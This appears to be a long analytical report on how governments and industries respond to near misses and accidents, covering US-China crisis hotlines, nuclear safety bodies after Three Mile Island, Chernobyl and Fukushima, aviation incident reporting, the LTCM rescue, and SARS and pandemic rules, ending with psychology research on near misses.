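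Chinese governments do not object to hotlines as such. Miller lists Chinese hotlines with South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and Taiwan, among others. The Taiwan link opened at the end of 2015, but Chinese officials stopped using it months later, in 2016, after Taiwan elected a president they distrusted.

### The September 2026 summit

Xi visited Washington in September 2026 for his second summit of the year with President Donald Trump, and called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises (Geo News, *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis*, 2026). Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their militaries. They also agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the one-page Chinese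 statement as light on details.

No recent military scare explains the timing. The two leaders were on unusually warm terms and had just extended a trade truce, so this looks like the agreements of 1998 and 2014, which also came with presidential summits. The summit left the dispute over Taiwan unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Taiwan is the most likely cause of a crisis in which the two militaries would need to talk.

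The American and Chinese governments have only promised to sign the new memorandum, but they have had working channels since 1998. They have lacked a Chinese official who is willing and allowed to answer while both governments are angry. Miller quotes a judgement that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved. Routine may help where trust is missing. Indian and Pakistani officers normally use their hotline every week, so a call during a crisis is ordinary and answering it concedes nothing. Even so, their commanders needed three days in May 2025 to agree on a ceasefire. The new memorandum would improve on the old links if it named officers who could take a call without waiting for political approval, and required them to speak regularly in quiet times.

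## Why did three reactor accidents produce such different safety bodies?

Nuclear-armed rivals found it hard to agree on safeguards partly because each feared they would help the other. The companies and governments that run nuclear plants have less reason for that fear, and all of them suffer if the public turns against reactors. Three accidents gave them cause to act. In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, but the building around it held and very little radioactivity escaped. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and contaminated land across Europe. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan and three reactors melted down, though most of the fallout that left the country drifted over the Pacific. Chernobyl and Fukushima were disasters and Three Mile Island was a near-catastrophe, but Three Mile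 Island led to the new body with the most influence over individual plants.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island's second reactor stuck open. A control-room light misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed, so they did not realise the reactor was losing cooling water, and they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Meserve (2009), a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in *The global nuclear safety regime* that no radioactive material escaped above the legal limits. Well over 100,000 people left the area anyway.

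President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, reported on 30 October. It blamed people more than equipment, according to AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The operators were poorly trained and their control room was confusing. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted to alert other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

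In their *Overall Conclusion*, Kemeny and his colleagues called for fundamental changes, above all in the attitudes of the NRC and the industry. The NRC held up new operating licences while it decided what to change. It then required better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans that covered the surrounding population, and it stationed more inspectors at the plants. Kemeny's group also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

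The President's Commission also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because obeying government rules did not guarantee safety. In December 1979, two months after the report and nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had announced the plan before the commission reported, so its advice can't have been the original cause, but it probably made the plan harder to weaken.

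### How chief executives came to police one another

The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the utilities' motive. Rees argues that each company had operated on its own before the accident, but that executives afterward believed one more accident, at the worst-run plant in the country, could close all the others. A company with an excellent plant therefore had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one a thousand miles away, and to accept inspectors so that the other company would have to accept them too.

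In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections. A team of about 20 visited each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other companies who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched crews handle simulated emergencies, and then wrote a report that avoided checklists. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the plant had to shut down. About 40 per cent of sites earned a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

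Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives, without their staff, and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a grade of 4 had to explain it to the others. This drew the attention of executives who would normally have left such matters to a plant manager. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

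Besides embarrassment, the utilities faced financial pressure. They insure their plants against damage through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees the grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and charges less for well-rated sites. The insurer also expects its customers to belong to INPO. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, which would make insurance hard to get, but that it had never needed to.

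INPO gained this influence slowly. It began giving chief executives an overall judgement of each station only in 1983, and added numerical grades later. The decisive case was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where, from December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on duty. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close, and a panel that INPO had convened then harshly criticized the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO therefore took almost nine years to show that it could force out a company's management, and it did so only alongside a government regulator with the legal power to shut the plant.

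Confidentiality is central to the arrangement and also its main weakness. INPO shows a plant's report to the company and the insurer but not to the public, because staff would speak less freely if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. It must make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company hasn't reported. But outsiders can't judge whether the grades are fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

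Events at Davis-Besse in 2002 support the critics. Workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for two decades. INPO later called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and required every American plant to study it, so the other operators did learn about this near miss, at least.

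Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Three Mile Island led to no treaty. It had harmed nobody abroad, and American regulators and companies could fix the problems it had exposed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, responded by starting safety missions in 1982. On these missions, foreign experts review a plant if the host government invites them.

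On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl were running an electrical test during a planned shutdown. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems, and the reactor's design made it unstable in that state. It exploded, and the building around it was not strong enough to contain the debris. Soviet leaders did not tell other countries. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected radioactivity that had not come from their own reactors, and Swedish officials began asking questions in Moscow. The Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. By then, according to the General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a study for the US Congress, radiation had spread over much of Europe, and governments there were confused and angry about the delay.

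The neighbours' first complaint was that nobody had warned them, and the IAEA already had a great deal of material on this problem. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the work back to a mutual assistance agreement that the IAEA signed with four Nordic countries in 1963. In 1967 the IAEA circulated model agreements for other countries to copy. It issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984, and in 1985 it issued guidelines on what a state should tell others when radioactive material might cross a border. These guidelines were voluntary, but after Chernobyl most governments could see the case for turning them into binding agreements.

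The IAEA also had a director, Hans Blix, whom both sides in the Cold War would talk to. He flew to Moscow in early May and inspected the site from the air, the first foreigner to do so. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two conventions. Experts from 62 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The member states adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* calls this a speed record for agreements between governments. The notification convention took effect a month later and the assistance convention the following February.

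Soviet cooperation made this possible. At a meeting in Vienna in late August, Soviet experts spoke frankly about most of the reactor's defects, although they tended to blame the operators more than the system. Embarrassment had pushed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to be open, but it was giving up very little.

Under the notification convention, a state that has an accident at a reactor, fuel plant or waste store, or during the transport of nuclear material, must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and pass on what it knows about the cause, the quantity released and the weather. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a quantity that could matter for another country's safety. The state that had the accident makes that judgement first, and some governments worried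 that this wording would permit the same delay as in April 1986. A state may also opt out of having disputes settled in court or by arbitration.

A separate article covers accidents with nuclear weapons, which states "may" report but don't have to. The Palomares crash of 1966 would therefore have created no duty to report under this convention. Most of the nuclear powers had not wanted to disclose minor weapons accidents. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* is looser still, since it lets each state decide whether it can help and on what terms.

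The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. But the convention's threshold for reporting has left a gap. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. The Russian government denied that its plant was responsible, and no country has reported an accident that would explain the release.

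Neither convention tried to prevent accidents. Some governments had proposed compulsory safety standards checked by international inspectors, since no IAEA expert had ever examined the reactor at Chernobyl. Many others objected that this would infringe their sovereignty and cost too much. The United States argued that binding standards would settle at the lowest level everyone could accept. Blix thought a few minimum rules might be feasible, but nobody proposed a specific text. The voluntary programme grew instead. The IAEA sent six operating safety missions in 1986 and eleven in 1989, and by the end of 1995 it had reviewed 69 plants in 28 countries. Fischer thought the missions were usually influential, although a government could ignore their advice.

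### The operators' association and the safety convention

Operators accepted more outside scrutiny than governments did. In May 1989, companies from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modelled on INPO. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. Teams from other companies review each plant and members exchange reports of mishaps, but the results are confidential.

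WANO found it easier to copy INPO's plant visits than its power over members. American executives shared a regulator, an insurer and a public that might turn against all of them at once. A Soviet ministry and a French state company shared none of these, and neither could threaten the other's insurance. They still had some reason to care about each other's safety because, as Meserve puts it, each country's nuclear programme is partly hostage to safety elsewhere.

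Governments took until 1994 to agree on a treaty about preventing accidents. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western officials were worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors in countries that could barely afford to maintain them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety commits its members to broad principles, such as putting safety first and separating the regulator from anyone who promotes nuclear power. Every three years, each state writes a report on its own plants, and the other states question it at a meeting in Vienna. The convention sets no detailed technical standards and provides for no inspections.

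This kind of review has little power to force a government to act. Japan belonged to the convention from the start, yet in 2011 its nuclear inspectors still worked under the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down over the next few days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings housing two of them and a fourth reactor. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

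Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, suggested that its experts review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random. Several governments resisted, and the action plan that member states endorsed that September only encouraged them to invite reviews. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the safety convention. It would have required new plants to be capable of preventing large releases of radioactivity, and owners to upgrade old plants towards the same goal. The United States and Russia were among its opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave some states under the old text and others under the new one.

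In February 2015 the members gave up on the amendment and issued the Vienna Declaration, which restates the amendment's aims as principles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its 2026 report that the declaration "does not establish new requirements". Before the accident, Meserve had wanted the IAEA to have the power to inspect reactors when it chose, but he expected an amendment to take many years of difficult negotiation.

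Governments refused compulsory standards and inspections after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the different outcomes don't show that they learned only from Chernobyl. After Chernobyl they could agree on something easier, a duty to warn other countries. That duty already existed in 2011, and Japan did notify the IAEA. The only large gap left in international law was the lack of compulsory standards and inspections, which governments had declined to adopt in 1986. They had less reason to adopt them after Fukushima, because little of its fallout reached other countries in harmful amounts and almost all of its victims were in Japan.

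National governments did much more. Japan shut down all its reactors, created a more independent regulator in 2012, and by the end of 2025 had restarted fewer than a third of the 54 it had before the accident. Germany closed eight reactors almost at once and the last in 2023. The European Union assessed whether its plants could withstand extreme floods and earthquakes, and the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators to cool a reactor if its other cooling systems failed. WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparations and aspects of plant design.

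### Did the accidents make reactors safer, or only rarer?

American plants run better than they did in the early 1980s. According to INPO, a typical plant then produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, most plants had no such shutdowns in a year, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen by a factor of seven. The improvement has lasted, though shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years.

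It is harder to say how much of this is due to the response to Three Mile Island. A plant that rarely shuts down also earns more, so owners had commercial reasons to improve. They also closed some of the worst plants, which raised the average even if the others did not improve. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found signs that American plants became safer because the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954. It also questions the popular view that Three Mile Island was the main turning point. In 1974 Congress had already broken up the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so part of the improvement may have come from a change that began before the accident.

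The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the accident with stricter rules and enforcement, and says a Republican Congress attacked them in the 1990s. The plants' safety indicators kept improving during those years. That could mean INPO and the pursuit of profit caused most of the improvement, or that the indicators miss the dangers strict regulation is meant to prevent. A record of few shutdowns, for example, would not have shown that Fukushima's sea wall was too low. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, a critical study on the website of an anti-nuclear group, finds that the inquiries into Three Mile Island and Fukushima identified the same failures, including a reliance on voluntary self-regulation and a refusal to believe in the risk.

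The number of severe accidents can't settle whether reactors have become safer since Fukushima. Meserve put the world's experience at about 13,000 reactor-years in 2009 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By March 2011 the total was roughly 14,000, with three accidents on the scale of those described here, or one in every 4,700 reactor-years. At that rate, 440 reactors would have an accident about every eleven years. Even if nothing had improved after Fukushima, the chance of fifteen years without another accident would be e^(−440 × 15 / 4,700), or about 25 per cent, so the lack of one since 2011 is encouraging but could easily be luck.

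Fewer reactors were built than the industry had planned, at least in the West. When Meserve wrote, no American company had ordered a new one for more than 30 years. Three Mile Island was only part of the reason. Orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, and companies later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974 but before the accident. By 2009 the NRC had applications for 26 new reactors. Only two of those, at Vogtle in Georgia, have started operating, and cheap natural gas and huge cost overruns did more than Fukushima to stop the rest. Construction went on elsewhere, and Blandford and May observed in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that the worldwide trend towards expansion continued after 2011, with many developing countries planning to build quickly.

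Closing a reactor removes the risk of a meltdown, but that alone doesn't make the people who lived near it safer overall. In Germany and Japan, coal plants ran longer for a time to replace the lost electricity, so people breathed more of the pollution that causes heart and lung disease.

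## What followed near misses in aviation, finance and public health?

The operators at Three Mile Island had not been warned that operators at another plant had made the same mistake. The crew of an airliner that crashed in 1974 likewise had not been warned of an earlier crew's mistake, and American aviation responded by setting up a reporting system that has collected accounts of near misses for fifty years. Reform went less well in finance and public health. After banks rescued a large hedge fund in 1998, Congress loosened regulation of the kind of contract the fund had traded. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to international health rules that worked poorly when COVID-19 appeared.

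### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out. The pilots took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. Their chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch they were flying, but only in its overhead view. The captain noticed the figure on the way down, discussed it with the crew and decided it did not apply. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

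The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, learned that a crew from another airline, United, had made the same mistake that October and landed safely. The pilots discovered their error only when they reviewed the approach on the ground. They reported it to a programme United had started that January, which let pilots report anonymously and without punishment. United warned its own pilots and contacted staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, at the Dulles tower. United's representative understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out. United saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA, and no system existed for warning other airlines.

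The FAA had known of the general problem for years. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that confusion over such clearances could be disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it the following June. A better reporting system might have alerted the crew of flight 514, but it could not have made the FAA act on warnings it already had.

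### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In May 1975, five months after the crash, the FAA began inviting people in aviation to report hazards and promised not to use the reports against them. William Reynard, who later directed the reporting system, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that many people distrusted an agency with the power to punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no such power, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for most of it.

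Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. An analyst reads the report, may phone the sender with questions, then deletes anything that could identify the people or companies involved. NASA returns the name strip from each form to the sender and keeps no copy. If the hazard is urgent, the staff alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also publish selected reports in a newsletter and a database.

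The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for the sender. The FAA may not use the report as evidence to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The sender must also have a clean record for the previous five years and have filed the report within ten days. The date-stamped strip returned to the sender proves that they filed in time. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme.

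The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million, with over 10,000 now arriving in most months. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

These numbers cannot show how common a hazard is. NASA's *ASRS* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one runway may mean only that more pilots have heard of the problem. Analysts are allowed to check a report only with its sender, and NASA cannot order a repair. In the first quarter it sent 130 alerts and received 108 responses, and the FAA and others were taking action on 70 of them. The system also depends on continued federal support. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, Wiles reports that some people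 feared cuts in 2025 because of a review that officials described as routine.

Nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. After the crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* estimates that this device and its successor helped cut crashes of this type from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The device probably did more than the reports to prevent a repeat of flight 514. The reports have been more useful for finding problems that no device yet solved. For example, they contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight.

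Aviation had experimented with incident reporting since the 1940s, but the crash made the case for a national system hard to resist, because investigators could identify the warning that had failed to reach the crew. United's near miss six weeks earlier had led only to a notice to United's pilots. Without the deaths in the crash, the FAA might have continued to treat such errors as a matter for each airline.

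### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a type of private investment fund, mainly for institutions and wealthy people, that faces few legal limits on borrowing. It had about $4.8 billion of its own capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long Term Capital Management*. The fund held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 4 per cent fall in their value would have wiped out its capital. It had also signed derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a total face value of more than $1 trillion.

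Many of LTCM's bets assumed that the prices of similar investments would move closer together. After Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August 1998, investors rushed into the safest assets and these prices moved further apart. By late September LTCM had lost most of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that if LTCM defaulted, its creditors would all sell the same assets at once and spread the losses. It brought the main creditors together on 23 September, and 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. They later wound it down and recovered their money.

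Nobody knows whether LTCM's failure would have caused a wider crisis. The Congressional Research Service noted at the time that economists disagreed about whether this kind of systemic risk existed. But the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury and the main financial regulators, took the risk seriously. Its 1999 report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, concluded that lenders had failed to restrain the fund. It also warned that some banks and securities firms were larger than hedge funds and generally had more debt for their size.

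The group recommended that hedge funds publish more information, that banks manage their dealings with them better, and that regulators get more power to examine brokers' unregulated affiliates. It did not propose regulating hedge funds directly. Requiring quarterly reports from the funds would have taken a new law, according to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*, and Congress did not pass one. That October, the General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* found that regulators examined individual firms and markets but neglected the links between them.

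Meanwhile, Congress was moving towards less regulation of derivatives. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more regulation. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the securities regulator publicly objected. In October, weeks after the rescue, Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from making new rules for these contracts. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 then exempted most private derivatives between large institutions from regulation. Its supporters argued that such institutions could look after themselves, and that doubts about whether the contracts were legal would drive the business abroad.

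The rescue probably made the danger easier to dismiss, because the creditors got their money back and taxpayers paid nothing. But it doesn't fully explain the outcome. Rubin and Greenspan had opposed Born's ideas four months earlier, and the banks that sold derivatives had a profitable business to defend. A chaotic default might have changed some minds.

LTCM made lenders more careful with hedge funds, and when another fund, Amaranth, lost about $6 billion in 2006, the damage did not spread. But heavy borrowing by banks and securities firms, the larger danger that the Working Group had mentioned, continued to grow.

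### The reforms after 2008

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The US government used public money to rescue the insurer American International Group, which had used derivatives to guarantee other firms against losses on mortgage investments and could not pay. Millions of people still lost their jobs or homes.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after Lehman's collapse. It moved many standard derivatives into clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. It required firms to report their trades to databases that regulators could search, and managers of large hedge funds to register and give regulators information about their risks. The act also created a council of regulators to watch for dangers across the financial system. The General Accounting Office had described the lack of such monitoring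 eleven years earlier. Internationally, regulators agreed in 2010 on the Basel III standards, which require banks to fund more of their lending with their own capital. Governments have since loosened some of the post-2008 rules.

Officials therefore understood much of the problem in 1999, and some of the remedies had already been proposed. The crisis made opposing them politically damaging. Dodd-Frank was also far broader than anything the Working Group had suggested after LTCM, so the near miss alone probably would not have produced it, even with a more sympathetic Congress.

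### SARS and the health regulations of 2005

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials concealed its extent for months. It spread to more than two dozen countries, infected about 8,000 people and killed 774. Health workers stopped the outbreak in July 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. This worked largely because people with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill. If the virus had spread easily before then, it might have caused a pandemic.

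The International Health Regulations then in force required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed in 1995 to revise them but had made slow progress. SARS made the work urgent, and outbreaks of bird flu in Asia kept attention on it. The member states adopted new regulations in May 2005, less than two years after the SARS outbreak ended, and these took effect in 2007.

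Under the new rules, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event might become an international health emergency, whatever the disease. The WHO may also act on information from doctors or the press and ask the government to confirm it. Each country promised to build the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect outbreaks. But the regulations provided no inspectors, no penalties and little money. By the first deadline, in 2012, only about a fifth of the member states said they were ready.

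COVID-19 exposed these weaknesses. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public reports online, not from a Chinese notification. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency, then its highest level of alert, on 30 January. Many governments still did little until March, so the delay in reporting was only part of the failure. An independent panel set up by the WHO's director-general concluded in 2021 that the regulations constrained rapid action more than they helped it.

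Some places that had suffered from SARS had built better safeguards of their own. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, had created a national command centre for epidemics and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. Its task was easier because it is an island and because the centre could act before the WHO declared an emergency.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries still have to agree on an annex about how they will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and who will receive the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it can take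 effect.

Developing countries remember that rich ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. The pandemic agreement aims to give the WHO 20 per cent of participating manufacturers' output in a pandemic, at least half of it free. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost all the regional groups that spoke at the start of a negotiating round in September 2026 raised contracts with manufacturers. African governments have proposed keeping samples and data under national or regional control until a company signs contracts covering access and benefits.

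Companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere, which would weaken this plan. Pakistan's delegate answered that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). Countries with large drug industries tend to worry that too many conditions would slow research. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has warned that "ideological polarisation" over access could derail the agreement, as Cullinan reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).

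After two weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, a co-chair, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The member states now aim to adopt the annex in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After the September round, however, some delegations had said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

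### Who pays, and who can safely report?

The aviation system was cheap, and taxpayers paid for it. Pilots gained some protection from punishment and airlines gained free information, so no powerful group had much reason to oppose it. Warning devices cost airlines money, but the FAA could order every competitor to buy them. The financial reforms threatened a profitable business and would have benefited future taxpayers who did not know they needed protection. Under the Pandemic Agreement, manufacturers in a few rich countries would bear much of the cost, while many of the benefits would go to poorer countries. No regulator can impose a settlement on them all.

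It is also harder to protect those who report problems outside aviation. A hedge fund that reveals its positions may help rivals trade against it. LTCM's partners believed this had happened to them when they sought new money in September 1998. Since Dodd-Frank, large funds have reported to regulators confidentially, which reduces that risk. A country with an outbreak cannot have the same protection. NASA can delete a pilot's name and still describe the hazard, but a warning about a new disease is of little use if nobody knows where it is spreading. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other governments restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The health regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but the WHO cannot punish governments that impose them or compensate countries harmed by them.

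Reform followed SARS even though the outbreak was contained, whereas containment may have prevented reform after LTCM. SARS had killed hundreds of people, done great economic damage in Asia and exposed a specific fault in the existing rules. Funding was harder to sustain once the disease had gone. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Houston, told Congress in March 2020 that his team had developed a SARS vaccine years earlier but could not find funding to test it in people.

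## Do people and governments learn from near misses?

People can interpret the same near miss in two ways. After the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, an observer could conclude that the financial system had coped with a shock or that it had come close to a crisis. Historical cases can't show which conclusion people tend to draw, because the cases differ in too many other ways. Psychologists have therefore run experiments in which groups differ only in what they know about a near miss, and other researchers have looked for patterns across airlines, cities and countries.

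### Escapes that reassure and escapes that alarm

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University suspected that people count a near miss as a success. For *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version of the story, a failure in another, and a near miss in a third, where luck prevented the failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly above the one who failed. An organisation that judges people this way may keep promoting managers who take bad risks until one of those risks leads to a failure.

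In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The near miss made them feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability they gave for a failure. This counts against one explanation that Dillon and Tinsley considered, that people were sensibly revising their estimates in light of new evidence. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the probability from applying rules. If so, giving officials an accurate figure for the risk may not change what they do.

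In his study of American nuclear command, Scott Sagan blamed careers, budgets and secrecy for the way organisations misread close calls. These experiments suggest that people would misread some close calls even without those influences. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes at fault, but that more basic psychological factors also play a part.

Households seem to make the same mistake. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that hearing about earlier lucky escapes could lower people's sense of danger and make them less likely to protect themselves.

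Near misses can also make people less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that interpreting a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to underestimate the danger and take more risk, while interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. It also held among people with different amounts of real experience of these hazards.

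Dillon, writing for PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, calls reassuring near misses "resilient" and alarming ones "vulnerable". If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may see their undamaged houses and decide that the city can withstand hurricanes. Or they may think about how the storm would have flooded them if it had weakened a few hours later.

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in real life, where people have more at stake than in an imagined hurricane. Dillon also cites a 1998 study of actual hurricane evacuations by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found no "cry wolf" effect. People who had been through an unnecessary evacuation did not stop responding to warnings. A false alarm is not quite the same as a lucky escape, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every harmless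 scare makes people complacent.

### Which near misses do airlines learn from?

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after accidents, and also after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a model for counts of rare events, to compare each airline with its own record at other times, so permanent differences between airlines, such as the weather on their usual routes, cannot explain the result.

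According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a category that the industry already recognised and knew had caused accidents before. Airlines may have learned something from other near misses too, but accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

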